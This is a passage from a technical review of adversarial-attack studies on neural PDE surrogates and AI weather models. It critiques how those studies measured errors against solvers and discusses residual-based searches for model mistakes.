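The paper then treats vulnerability as magnitude times concentration. Suppose an attacker may change $k$ inputs by up to $\varepsilon$ each, the changes are small, and different inputs affect the output in unrelated ways. The largest relative output change is then

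$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert s\rVert_2}{\lVert F(x)\rVert_2}\cdot\rho(k),\qquad \rho(k)=\sqrt{\frac{s_{(1)}^2+\dots+s_{(k)}^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

where $s_{(1)}$ is the largest sensitivity, $s_{(2)}$ the next largest and so on. The first factor measures how sensitive the model is overall. The second is the share of that sensitivity that an attacker can reach with $k$ inputs. Roy and colleagues prove that $\rho(1)$ is at least $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. In the example with three inputs, $\rho(1)$ is 0.94 and the bound is 0.71.

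According to the paper, POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is extremely concentrated but low in magnitude, which limits the damage. However, the paper measures magnitude by the mean sensitivity, whereas the formula requires $\lVert s\rVert_2$. The mean is low because almost all of the 102 inputs have practically no effect. By the definition of $d_{\text{eff}}$, $\lVert s\rVert_2$ is approximately 102 times the mean, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, and the third column of the table shows the result.

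| | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | Mean sensitivity | $\lVert s\rVert_2$, recalculated | One-entry success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 24.5% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 | 17.1% |
| MIMONet | 31.93 | 0.0023 | 0.042 | 9.4% |
| NOMAD | 31.32 | 0.0022 | 0.040 | 8.6% |

The four models thus have similar magnitudes and differ mainly in concentration. Multiplying the recalculated magnitude by $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$ ranks POD-DeepONet first, then S-DeepONet, then the other two, matching the order of the one-entry success rates. Using the mean sensitivity instead would put POD-DeepONet last. The two-factor account therefore works better for one-entry attacks with the recalculated magnitudes than with the paper's own numbers.

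It doesn't explain why the success rate on S-DeepONet jumps from 17% to 94.5% with three entries. The formula allows every input the same change $\varepsilon$, but the search limited the new value instead. At the ends of the wall, the heat flux is near zero in every simulation, which is two standard deviations below the mean. The attacker can therefore raise these values by up to three standard deviations on every test input, while an inlet velocity near its mean can move by only one. S-DeepONet is especially sensitive to the last few heat-flux values, which its recurrent network reads just before it produces its result. POD-DeepONet is barely sensitive to the heat flux at all, so attacks succeed only on test inputs whose velocity is far enough from the mean. This would explain why its success rate stays below 30%.

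### What the attacks measured

The search maximized the change in a surrogate's output, and the paper and its appendices report no solver run at a changed input. The 1.5% figure is the surrogates' mean difference from the solver over the test set, while the 37% to 63% figures are the largest changes found in each surrogate's own output. Attacks that passed the paper's thresholds, which ranged from 10% to 40%, changed the output by 24% to 42% on average, depending on the model.

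The output change is still meaningful if someone falsifies a sensor reading, because the heat exchanger itself keeps running as before and the correct answer is still the solution for the clean input. The surrogates are accurate on clean inputs, so the output change differs from the error measured against that solution (the fixed-reference error) by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. One false reading could therefore badly mislead an operator who trusts the surrogate. But the operator could be misled just as badly by running Fluent with the same reading, so the solver-referenced error is needed to show that the neural network has a weakness of its own.

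Measuring robustness against a fixed reference can favor a useless model. In *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) added noise to the inputs of several heat-exchanger surrogates, apparently trained on the same simulations, but still measured error against the clean solutions. The error of one model, KCN, rose by only 1.5% of its original value. According to the paper, KCN largely ignores its inputs, and its error was already 16.3% without noise.

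### Most one-entry attacks probably found no mistake

Every successful one-entry attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature, as did 79% of those on S-DeepONet. In the training data, velocity, temperature and peak heat flux vary independently, so replacing the velocity with another value from the training range produces another ordinary operating condition. The surrogates have a mean error of 1.3% to 1.5% on such conditions. Rare failures are possible, but it would be surprising if 9% to 25% of test inputs had one nearby.

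The results of Kobayashi and colleagues also make this unlikely. They tested a different version of MIMONet, and its largest error on 310 ordinary test cases was 1.05%. On 50 new simulations with velocity, temperature and peak heat flux all about 15% outside their training ranges, its mean error was 1.75% and its largest was 3.82%.

A correct model must respond strongly to the inlet velocity. The fluid is incompressible, so its average speed through any cross-section is proportional to the inlet velocity. Raising the inlet velocity from 4.0 to 4.77 m/s makes the flow 19% faster and increases pressure differences by between 19% and 42%, depending on whether viscosity or inertia matters more. In the successful one-entry attacks, the main velocity component changed by 15% to 17% on average, which is about what a correct model would predict.

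The pressure changed by 61% to 73%, more than this estimate, but the scale of these percentages is unclear. The paper lists training pressures from 98,450 to 102,380 Pa, a range of only about 4%, so a 70% change in absolute pressure would be far outside the data and would have failed the z-score check. The percentages may refer to outputs rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. On that scale, a pressure of 100,500 Pa becomes 0.043, and a shift of just 50 Pa is a 59% change. The velocity percentages could have the same problem, so their agreement with the physical estimate is only suggestive.

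Successful one-entry attacks also changed the outputs of MIMONet and NOMAD by nearly the same amounts. Pressure and the three velocity components changed on average by 72.6%, 17.3%, 15.4% and 35.0% for MIMONet, and by 71.6%, 17.3%, 15.3% and 34.9% for NOMAD. The 30% threshold makes the totals similar, but it doesn't determine how the change divides among the four outputs. Two differently built networks are more likely to agree this closely if both are following the true solution than if both are failing. Following the true solution would also explain why the predictions passed the z-score check, since they would be normal for a different inlet velocity.

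#### What the paper's theorem implies

Roy and colleagues present a theorem as proof that accurate surrogates are inevitably vulnerable. It assumes that, near a clean input, the surrogate's output is within $\eta$ of the solver's and its derivatives are within $L\eta$ of the solver's derivatives, for some constant $L$. Some change of size $\varepsilon$ to a single input then moves the surrogate's output by at least

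$$\varepsilon\,s^{G}_{\max}-\varepsilon L\eta-O(\varepsilon^2)$$

where $s^{G}_{\max}$ is the solver's largest sensitivity to any one input. As the surrogate improves, $\eta$ approaches zero, and the bound approaches the change in the true solution.

The theorem is reasonable, but it undermines the paper's claim. If a surrogate satisfies the assumption and the changed input lies in the region where the assumption holds, the surrogate is still within $\eta$ of the solver at that input. Its solver-referenced error is then small, however far its output moves.

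The defences that Roy and colleagues propose have the same problem. They suggest training surrogates to have a higher $d_{\text{eff}}$ and lower sensitivity, but POD-DeepONet's $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 1.02 may be correct. POD-DeepONet predicts the flow to within about 1.5%, which it could not do without using the inlet velocity, so velocity must be the one input that strongly affects its output. The temperature can then have only about a hundredth of the velocity's influence. If the real flow behaves the same way, a surrogate with a $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 32 is responding to inputs that should have little effect on its predictions.

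### Attacks on the heat flux probably found real mistakes

POD-DeepONet's output barely depends on the heat-flux values (its sensitivity to them is about $10^{-12}$), yet its test error is only 1.52%, so the heat flux can't have much effect on pressure and velocity in these simulations. Raising three values at the end of the wall from near zero to the upper limit adds only 4% to 11% to the total heat, depending on the profile's peak, so the true flow should hardly change.

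S-DeepONet reacted strongly to such changes. In about half of its successful three-entry attacks, the search had altered only heat-flux values, and the output changed by 43% on average. The triangle inequality gives a lower limit on the solver-referenced error:

$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-G(x+\delta)\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x)\rVert-\lVert G(x+\delta)-G(x)\rVert-\lVert F(x)-G(x)\rVert$$

If the true solution moved by 3%, the error would be at least $43-3-1.5=38.5$%. The transfer results support this conclusion. When the other surrogates received inputs that had fooled S-DeepONet, their outputs rarely changed by more than 30%. If two models' outputs change by very different amounts, at least one model must predict the effect of the input change incorrectly.

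MIMONet and NOMAD probably make smaller mistakes of the same kind. Attacks that change one input succeed about 9% of the time on each model, and attacks that change ten succeed 36% of the time on MIMONet and 62% on NOMAD. All but two of the 102 inputs are heat-flux values, so most of the additional changes must be to the heat flux, which should have little effect on the true flow.

A plausible cause of these mistakes is that every training profile is a half sine wave, so the training data include changes to the whole profile but never to one value alone. A network can be very sensitive to individual values and still fit these data, as long as the effects of those values cancel out on a half sine wave. This would explain why four models with nearly the same test error have such different sensitivities.

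### The changed inputs are not all within the training data

Roy and colleagues say that all changed inputs lie within the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training inputs. This is true of a changed velocity or temperature, but not of a changed heat-flux value. Any weighted average of the half-sine training profiles is another half sine wave, so a profile with one altered value lies outside the hull.

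The violation is largest at the ends of the wall, where S-DeepONet is most sensitive. The heat flux there is near zero in every training simulation, but a replacement value must be at least 6,285 W/m². Even a half sine wave with a peak of 20,000 W/m² stays below 6,285 W/m² over roughly the first and last tenth of the wall. The paper treats the replacement values as normal because it uses a single mean and standard deviation for all 100 positions.

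The published statistics also suggest that the training profiles are less varied than the paper reports. The paper gives peak values between 8,000 and 20,000 W/m², which would make the mean over all positions about 8,800 W/m². The reported mean of 12,588 W/m² and standard deviation of 6,303 W/m² almost exactly fit peaks between about 18,000 and 22,000 W/m². If the peaks are in that range, the heat flux at any position varies by only about 10% either way in the training data.

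The paper also argues that the attacks would pass a test based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of values is. But its calculation treats the 102 inputs as independent, while the 100 heat-flux values always rise and fall together. A monitor that accounted for this correlation would immediately detect a single altered value. A simpler check is to fit a half sine wave to the 100 readings and look for values that don't match. If the real heat flux always has this shape, the surrogate could also take the peak value as its only heat-flux input, which would make these attacks impossible.

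### The random baseline, and the solver runs that are missing

The low success rates of random changes show that a random fault is unlikely to change the output by more than 30%, and that a search is needed to find the few changes that do. A random one-entry change has only a 1 in 102 chance of altering the inlet velocity, and 50 such changes all miss it 61% of the time. The search used up to 6,000 predictions for each one-entry attack. Roy and colleagues take the low rates as evidence that the search found genuine structural weaknesses, but the rates don't show that the resulting outputs are wrong. A perfect surrogate would show the same contrast between random and searched changes, because the real flow also depends on a few inputs much more than on the rest.

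A modest number of solver runs would settle the matter. The one-entry attacks on velocity and temperature might not require any new runs. Three numbers describe every ordinary operating condition, so one could estimate the correct solutions by interpolating between the 1,546 existing simulations. Kobayashi and colleagues have published their heat-exchanger data and trained models, so others could try this.

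Checking the attacks on the heat flux requires new simulations, because no existing one contains an altered profile. Simulating about 20 of the three-entry attacks on S-DeepONet would be enough to show whether the failures are common. At 45 to 90 minutes each, the runs would take 15 to 30 hours on one 16-core processor. They should include some random values at the same wall positions, to show whether S-DeepONet fails on almost any change or only on carefully chosen ones. The results for each run should include the change in the solver's solution and the surrogate's error relative to that solution.

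The new runs would also have to use the original solver settings, which are not entirely clear. Roy and colleagues describe the flow as laminar, while Kobayashi and colleagues, whose data appear to be the same, say they used a turbulence model.

### A defence tested on Burgers' equation

A month later, three members of the group proposed a defence in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, where they overstate the first study's results. They report success rates "exceeding 98% across four architectures", but at the 30% threshold only S-DeepONet with five or ten changed entries reached that level. The other three models never exceeded 62.3%. They may mean a lower threshold, but they don't name one. They also give the clean errors as below $10^{-5}$, when they were 1.3% to 1.5%. Finally, they claim that the solver's solution stays close to the original under attack, which the first study never tested.

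The new experiments, however, measure the solver-referenced error. They use a DeepONet for Burgers' equation with a viscosity of 0.1 and 64 grid points. Differential evolution adds a smooth bump to the initial condition, and the solver computes the correct solution for the changed input. The bump is about 20 grid points wide and up to 0.3 high, which is 30% to 60% of the initial condition's typical peak.

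The defence has two parts. The first is active learning, which starts with 50 smooth initial conditions and repeats these steps until it has used 600 simulations:

1. Attack the current surrogate to find where bumps cause the largest errors.
2. Create 20 new initial conditions, some smooth and some with bumps in those places, and run the solver on them.
3. Retrain the surrogate on all the data so far.

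To protect accuracy on clean inputs, the method raises the minimum share of smooth samples whenever the clean error grows by more than 10%. It also places an input denoiser, a small network, in front of the DeepONet. The denoiser compresses the 64 input values to 32 numbers, expands them again and blends the result with the original input in a learned proportion.

The table gives the mean relative L2 errors. All the methods used 600 simulations.

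| | Clean inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on smooth inputs | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% of training inputs with random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoiser, smooth inputs only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning and denoiser | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The 12.15% error is a real failure of the standard surrogate, because it is measured against the solver's solution for the same input. Training on randomly bumped inputs with their correct solutions removes most of the error, much as random changes did in Sun's Burgers experiments.

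In the last row, the attacked error (0.83%) is lower than the clean error (1.21%), which shows that the search didn't find the worst case. The attacker could choose a bump of zero height, which leaves the input unchanged, so the largest error within the budget must be at least the clean error on the same inputs. The worst-case error of the defended surrogate is therefore unknown. The search may have maximized the output change, as in the first study, and computed the solver-referenced error only afterwards.

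It is also unclear why the denoiser helps. According to the paper, it filters out the attacker's changes. But a bump in the initial condition changes the true solution, so a surrogate that removed the bump would have a larger solver-referenced error. The denoiser must therefore preserve most of the bump, and the improvement may come from easier training or the larger network.

Active learning may also have benefited from longer training. The standard surrogate trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data), while active learning added 100 epochs after each of about 28 rounds. If each round continued from the previous weights, the surrogate processed about eight times as many training samples in total, which could explain why its error on clean inputs halved. The paper reports a single run of each method. It also uses the same kind of attack for training and testing, so the results don't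 show whether the defence would work against other changes, such as the altered heat-flux values on which S-DeepONet performs badly.

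## Searching for large residuals in physics-informed networks

A few new solver runs would show whether the heat-exchanger attacks found real mistakes, but each run takes up to 90 minutes. The PDE residual is the amount by which a prediction violates the equation. A perfect surrogate has a residual of zero at every input, so we can look for mistakes without a solver by searching for inputs with large residuals.

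Researchers use "adversarial" for two searches that maximize the residual. In a plain PINN, which has no input function, the search moves points in space and time to where the residual is large, usually to find better training points. In a physics-informed DeepONet, the search changes the input function, as the attacks in earlier sections do.

### Moving points in space and time

A PINN's training loss is computed from the equation's residual at only a finite set of collocation points, so the residual can be large between them. In *Adversarial Training for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) use PGD to find such places. After training the network on an initial set of points, they shift each point by a random amount of up to $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. They then run up to 20 PGD steps to raise the residual, which can move each coordinate by up to another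 $\varepsilon$, and move any point that leaves the domain back to its edge. They add the points with the largest residuals to the training set, retrain the network and repeat the search.

Drawing points at random works badly when the failure region is small. Suppose a network is accurate except in a patch 1% as wide and 1% as high as a square domain. The patch covers 0.01% of the area, so 1,000 random points all miss it about 90% of the time. A gradient search can reach the patch from outside if the residual starts to rise some distance from it.

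Li, Shi and colleagues conclude that the search works regardless of the size of the failure region or the number of dimensions. This claim is too strong, because a point still has to start near each peak, as they acknowledge elsewhere. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ on a domain of width 2, a point can search a tenth of the domain's width along each axis, which covers 1% of a square but one ten-billionth of a ten-dimensional cube.

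They tested the method on four problems. The solution to the Poisson problem has narrow ridges and valleys, and the multiscale elliptic problem has a rapidly oscillating coefficient. In the Burgers problem, a steep front forms in the middle of the domain. The Allen–Cahn equation describes how a mixture separates into two phases. The table compares the search with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads random points evenly, and with three methods that add points in rounds: uniform random sampling; RAR, which draws extra random points and keeps those with the largest residuals; and SAIS, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the high-residual points and samples from it.

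| | Latin hypercube | Uniform | RAR | SAIS | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, relative mean squared error | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Burgers, relative mean squared error | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| Allen–Cahn, relative mean squared error | 0.53 | 0.033 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| Multiscale elliptic, mean squared residual | 0.47 | 0.0017 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.00029 |

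The gradient search did best in every row, but the comparison has several weaknesses. On the Poisson problem, the Latin hypercube network trained for 50,000 epochs, while the networks that received points in rounds trained for 600,000. For Allen–Cahn, the paper shows runs of Latin hypercube sampling and RAR that failed, although both methods sometimes succeeded. The multiscale row compares residuals, which the search is designed to reduce, rather than solution errors. The result on that problem also depended on the search radius, and training could fail with $\varepsilon=0.4$.

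The Allen–Cahn problem exposes a weakness of the residual itself. The equation is

$$\partial_t u = 0.0001\,\partial_{xx}u+5(u-u^3)$$

and $u=0$ satisfies it exactly. A network can therefore follow the initial condition for a short time and then drift to a flat, wrong prediction near zero. The residual there is almost zero, so a search finds nothing to correct. Li, Shi and colleagues avoid this by starting all the points at times up to 0.2 and limiting how far they can move. The points then spread to later times over about four rounds, after the network has learned the earlier ones.

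The journal version, *PINNs failure region localization and refinement through white-box adversarial attack* (2026), calls the method WbAR. Its abstract lists high-dimensional Poisson equations among the tests and no longer mentions Allen–Cahn.

### Two variants, PIAT and RAMS

*PIAT* (Shekarpaz, Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2022) trains the network on the moved points instead of adding them to a growing set. Each coordinate can move by up to 0.05. The method also moves points on the boundary and at time zero, where the network has to match known values, and looks up the correct value at each new position. Keeping the old value would be the same mistake as using the clean input's solution for a changed input.

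PIAT's largest reported gain depends on the amount of training data. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a fourth-order equation with unstable waves, the test loss with 20 boundary points was $1.1\times10^{-3}$ for a plain PINN and $2.6\times10^{-6}$ for PIAT. With 40 boundary points, the losses were $4.9\times10^{-6}$ and $4.0\times10^{-6}$, so the gain almost disappeared. The 20-point baseline is also uncertain, because another table lists $5.9\times10^{-5}$ for what appears to be the same plain PINN. On a ten-dimensional Allen–Cahn problem, PIAT reduced the loss from 0.0028 to 0.0012.

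*RAMS* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes the limit on how far a point can move. It treats the points' positions as trainable parameters and uses Adam, a standard optimizer, to increase the squared residual, requiring only that the points stay inside the domain. It can be added to other sampling methods. On Burgers' equation, it reduced the mean relative L2 error of random sampling from 18.1% to 1.0%. But Raissi and colleagues had reached 0.067% on the same problem with an ordinary PINN and twice as many interior points, so the choice of points may matter less than this comparison suggests.

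RAMS has a clearer advantage in high dimensions. Ouyang and colleagues solved a Poisson equation whose solution is a single bump, $\exp(-10\lVert x\rVert^2)$, on a cube of width 2. In ten dimensions, the bump exceeds 1% of its height in only about 0.005% of the volume, so about one of their 20,000 random points falls there. A network that returns zero almost everywhere fits nearly all the other points. Networks trained on random points had a relative squared error near 1 from seven dimensions upward, no better than always predicting zero. RAMS kept the error below 0.01 even in ten dimensions.

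In *Adversarial Adaptive Sampling*, Tang et al. (2024) choose the training points and train the network by solving a single min-max problem.

#### RAMS for input functions

Ouyang and colleagues also use RAMS to move the input functions of a DeepONet. Changing each sensor value separately by gradient steps produces jagged functions, so after each step the researchers replace every value with a weighted average of all the values, giving nearby ones the most weight. The weights come from the Gaussian random field that generated the training functions. This keeps the functions smooth, but the search has no clean input to stay near and no explicit limit on the functions' size. For a linear equation, doubling the input can double the residual without changing the relative error, so a large residual may only reflect a large input.

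The resulting functions are useful for training. For a physics-informed DeepONet on a diffusion–reaction equation, RAMS lowered the error on the roughest test functions from about 25% to 8%. In a test on the advection equation, the search added only about 2% to the training time.

RAMS can also choose inputs for a DeepONet trained on solver data. It selects the functions with the largest residuals from 1,000 random ones, uses gradient steps to increase those residuals further, and runs the solver only on the final functions. For waves in a material with two different wave speeds, this reduced the error by 23% with 50 training samples and by 63% with 200, compared with random sampling. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the residual is a better guide once the network has learned more of the physics. Part of the gain may come from the initial selection rather than the gradient steps.

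### Attacking the input of a physics-informed DeepONet

Huang and colleagues train DeepONets to withstand changes to their input functions. For the Poisson equation $-u''=f$, the interior residual at a changed source is

$$r(f+\delta)=-\big(F(f+\delta)\big)''-(f+\delta)$$

PGD needs only derivatives of the network to maximize this residual together with the boundary residual. In most of the experiments, the network first trains on clean inputs for 5,000 steps. PGD then attacks a new batch of inputs every 1,000 training steps, taking 40 gradient steps each time. Over 50,000 training steps with batches of 100, that comes to 4,500 attacked inputs and 180,000 residual gradients. A search for error measured against a solver would need a solver run for each of those gradients.

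They compare three models. The plain model trains on clean inputs, and the adversarially trained model on attacked ones. The third, StablePDENet, also trains on attacked inputs but adds a penalty on how much the residual changes:

$$Q=\frac{\lVert r(a+\delta)-r(a)\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2+10^{-6}}$$

For the Poisson equation, the change in the interior residual is $-\big(F(f+\delta)-F(f)\big)''-\delta$. It is zero when the prediction changes by exactly the amount that the extra source $\delta$ should cause. The penalty therefore discourages only wrong responses, whereas a penalty on the output change would also discourage correct ones.

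The table gives mean relative L2 errors in percent. Each cell lists the error on clean inputs, then at $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.10$. The budget is pointwise for the first three equations and band-limited for Helmholtz.

| | Plain | Adversarially trained | StablePDENet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.2 / 54 / 106 | 2.0 / 5.3 / 9.6 | 2.3 / 2.7 / 4.3 |
| Poisson | 6.6 / 791 / 1,560 | 2.6 / 4.1 / 7.9 | 1.5 / 2.6 / 4.5 |
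| Burgers | 6.4 / 43 / 89 | 7.3 / 15.1 / 28.3 | 7.2 / 9.6 / 15.6 |
| Helmholtz, wavenumber 11.0 | 32.6 / 34.7 / 36.8 | 9.0 / 8.6 / 8.5 | 6.5 / 6.1 / 6.1 |

On the first three equations, adversarial training removed most of the error under attack. The penalty then reduced the remaining error by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 on all four equations. On the heat equation, the error on clean inputs roughly doubled as robustness improved.

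These errors are measured against a solver, but the test favors the two trained models, because Huang and colleagues searched only for changes that fool the plain model and then tested all three models on them. The other two may have weaknesses that these changes don't expose. A fairer test would attack each model separately. The experiments also don't include a model trained on randomly changed inputs. In Sun's Burgers experiments, training on such inputs with correct solutions gave much of the benefit, and a physics-informed model could train on them without any solver runs.

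### When a small residual means a small error

For a linear equation, write $A$ for the operator that takes a solution to the left-hand side of the equation, together with its boundary and initial values. The solver's solution $G(a)$ has no residual, so the residual of the surrogate's prediction is $r(a)=A\big(F(a)-G(a)\big)$. If $A$ has a bounded inverse, then

$$\lVert F(a)-G(a)\rVert\le C\,\lVert r(a)\rVert,\qquad C=\lVert A^{-1}\rVert$$

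This is the inverse-stability bound. A small residual guarantees a small error when $C$ is small, but when $C$ is large, a prediction can almost satisfy the equation and still be far from the solution.

For the Poisson equation on an interval of length one, with exact boundary values, the error is at most $C=1/\pi^2$ (about 0.10) times the residual. But a large residual can accompany a tiny error. An error of $0.001\sin(50\pi x)$ produces a residual with an amplitude of about 25, while an error of $0.5\sin(\pi x)$ produces one of about 5. A search for the largest residual would choose the first, although the second error is 500 times as large.

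The gap between residual and error also appears in trained networks. In the Poisson problem of Li, Shi and colleagues, 12 rounds of training reduced the largest residual from over 6,000 to about 3.5, a factor of roughly 1,700, while the relative mean squared error fell only from 4.27 to 0.26, a factor of 17.

The residual must include the boundary and initial conditions. For the Poisson equation, adding a constant to the prediction, however large, leaves the interior residual unchanged. The plain model of Huang and colleagues probably had a similar error. Per unit of change in the source, its total residual changed by 12.8 and its error by 9.7. With $C=0.10$, the interior residual could account for at most 1.3 of that error change, so most of the rest must have come from wrong boundary values.

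Time-dependent problems can have a large $C$ because errors grow. Near $u=0$, and ignoring diffusion, an error $e$ in the Allen–Cahn equation grows approximately as $e'=5e+r$. A constant residual of 0.01 then leads to an error of about 0.29 at time one, nearly 30 times the residual. In chaotic flows, errors can grow exponentially until they are as large as the flow itself, so the bound soon becomes useless.

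For nonlinear equations, Huang and colleagues prove a local version of the bound:

$$\lVert F(a)-G(a)\rVert\le\frac{\lVert r(a)\rVert}{\beta-L\rho/2}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the residual responds to small errors near the true solution, and $L$ measures how quickly that response changes farther away. The bound assumes that the error is already below $\rho$ and that $L\rho<\beta$. The residual alone isn't enough to check the first assumption, which a flat, wrong Allen–Cahn prediction may violate. The bounds also refer to the residual everywhere, while a program computes it at a limited number of points. Huang and colleagues therefore say that their analysis doesn't certify a trained model.

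### A sensitive equation or a badly trained network

The Helmholtz equation, $-u''-\kappa^2u=f$, makes it possible to separate these two causes of error, because its exact solution is known. If the source contains the wave $\sin(n\pi x)$, the solution contains the same wave multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(n\pi)^2-\kappa^2}$$

As the wavenumber $\kappa$ approaches resonance at $3\pi\approx9.42$, the factor for the third wave grows without limit. The largest factor is the solution's sensitivity to the source. It is also the constant $C$ in the error bound when the boundary values are exact. A residual of 0.01 in the third wave therefore corresponds to an error of 0.0003 at $\kappa=11.0$ but 0.0053 at $\kappa=9.5$. At exactly $\kappa=3\pi$, adding any amount of the third wave to a prediction leaves the residual unchanged.

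Huang and colleagues trained models at three wavenumbers. The table compares the exact sensitivity with StablePDENet's and gives the errors on clean inputs.

| Wavenumber | Exact sensitivity | StablePDENet's sensitivity | Plain model's error | StablePDENet's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 32.6% | 6.5% |
| 9.9 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 14.2% | 4.2% |
| 9.5 | 0.528 | 0.514 | 17.7% | 2.7% |

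The plain model was least accurate at 11.0, where the equation is least sensitive. StablePDENet had an error of only 6.5% with the same architecture, so the plain model's 32.6% error came mainly from bad training, not from the equation.

StablePDENet's sensitivity increased 17-fold between the first and last rows, almost exactly the increase that the equation requires. Its relative error fell, but an engineer who measured only output change would conclude that the model had become much less reliable. Near resonance, the third wave dominates most solutions, so a network that predicts this one wave well has a small relative error. The fall in error therefore doesn't mean that resonance makes the problem easier in general. Huang and colleagues also raised the weight of the boundary conditions in the training loss from 2 to about 200 as $\kappa$ approached resonance, which may have helped reduce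 the error.

A model's output can also change by the right amount under attack and still be wrong. At $\kappa=11.0$, the size of the plain model's change was within 2% of the exact solution's, but the difference between the two changes was 25% of the exact change. StablePDENet's change was about 10% too small, but it differed from the exact change by only 13%. Telling a bad model from a sensitive equation therefore requires comparing the two changes as whole fields, not just their sizes.

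### Where the residual can't replace a solver

The residual is most useful when a solver run takes hours and the surrogate is a smooth function of position and time, as PINNs and DeepONets usually are. Automatic differentiation then gives every derivative in the equation. For a surrogate that returns values on a grid, the search has to estimate the derivatives from neighboring values. This works for smooth fields, but near a steep front even the correct solution can appear to have a large residual. Darcy flow poses a similar problem because its coefficient jumps between two values.

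A large residual may come from a harmless ripple, so the search should keep several different candidates and run the solver on each. A low residual is weak evidence of accuracy unless $C$ is known and small. Running the solver on some low-residual inputs too would show whether the search is missing flat but wrong predictions like those in the Allen–Cahn problem.

Some surrogates don't return enough information to compute a residual. The FNO in the Burgers benchmark, for example, returns only the velocity at $t = 1$. The equation contains $\partial_t u$, which can't be calculated from a single time, and the final field alone doesn't show whether the flow could have reached it from the given initial condition. Returning the solution at a few widely spaced times doesn't help much, because the estimated time derivative would be too inaccurate. For such a surrogate, the search needs either a solver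 or a version of the surrogate retrained to predict the solution at closely spaced times.

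## Attacks on AI weather models

Forecasting agencies now use neural surrogates for everyday weather forecasting, alongside their physics-based models. A physics-based model solves the equations for the atmosphere's motion, temperature and moisture, usually on a supercomputer. An AI weather model instead predicts the state of the global atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, takes that prediction as its next input, and repeats this until it reaches the desired time.

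FourCastNet, one of the first AI weather models, is closely related to the FNO. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) traces its design to the adaptive Fourier neural operator (AFNO), which combines a Fourier transform with a type of network developed for images. FourCastNet's successor, the spherical Fourier neural operator (SFNO), uses waves suited to a globe.

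AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with short physics-based forecasts. Researchers can check a forecast from an unaltered input against the weather that followed, but they have no such record for an altered input because the atmosphere was never in that state. Only a physics-based model can estimate what would have followed.

Three studies have searched for small input changes that produce false forecasts. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) and *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both attacked versions of FourCastNet. All three used white-box searches, which require access to the model's weights. This is realistic because the developers of many leading weather models publish the weights.

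| | Imgrund and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Arif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GenCast on a 1° grid | FourCastNet, retrained on one variable on a 5.6° grid; CLCRN, a graph network for North America | FourCastNet with 20 variables on a 0.25° grid |
| Limit on the change | Zero mean and a small standard deviation for each variable | 2.5 standard deviations at any point, plus a penalty for each wavelet component | Penalties on extreme or uneven fields; in some tests, one variable or region only |
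| Goal | Extreme wind, heat or rain in a chosen place two days later | For temperature, a forecast 9 to 10 K higher or lower in a chosen place | A 24-hour forecast that resembles the weather at 120 hours |
| Reference | The usual climate and the clean forecast | The clean forecast plus the desired change | The target and the actual weather at 24 hours |

None of the three measured its results against a physics-based forecast from the changed state.

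### Why a changed forecast may be right

The atmosphere amplifies small differences. A difference that doubles every two days, for example, is 32 times as large after ten days. Two accurate physics-based forecasts that start from slightly different states can therefore end up far apart.

A fair test would run a physics-based model $G$ from both states and compare its change with that of the AI model $F$:

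$$\big[F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big]-\big[G(x+\delta)-G(x)\big]$$

Subtracting the clean forecasts helps because the two models disagree even without an attack. For cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in 2010, Baño-Medina and colleagues found that 36-hour forecasts of the winds' kinetic energy had errors of 58 m²/s² for SFNO and 82 m²/s² for a leading physics-based model. An ordinary error measured against the solver would include this disagreement. The comparison works best over a few days, before the chaotic growth of small differences makes even two good physics-based models diverge.

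An AI weather model can also respond too little to small changes in its input. Baño-Medina and colleagues cite earlier work in which tiny differences in the starting state didn't grow in AI models as they do in physics-based ones. A search that maximizes output change can't find this kind of failure.

### Gradients through a diffusion model

GenCast is a diffusion model that produces each 12-hour step by starting from random noise and removing it in about 40 stages, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere. A two-day forecast has four such steps, so an attacker computing an exact gradient would have to backpropagate through about 160 network evaluations. The random noise also makes attacks harder, because a change to the input that works with one draw of noise may fail with another.

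Imgrund and colleagues approximate the forecast with eight network evaluations. Their search is a form of PGD and works as follows:

1. For each 12-hour step, draw one noise level from the first half of the schedule, where the noise is heavy, and one from the second half.
2. Start from random noise at the first level, reduce it to the second level with one network evaluation, and remove the rest with another.
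3. Use the result as input for the next step, until the forecast reaches two days.
4. Compute the gradient of the forecast wind, temperature or rain at the target with respect to both input states, and update the change.
5. Subtract the global mean of the change from each variable, and shrink the change if its standard deviation exceeds the budget.
6. Repeat 50 times, with new noise each time.

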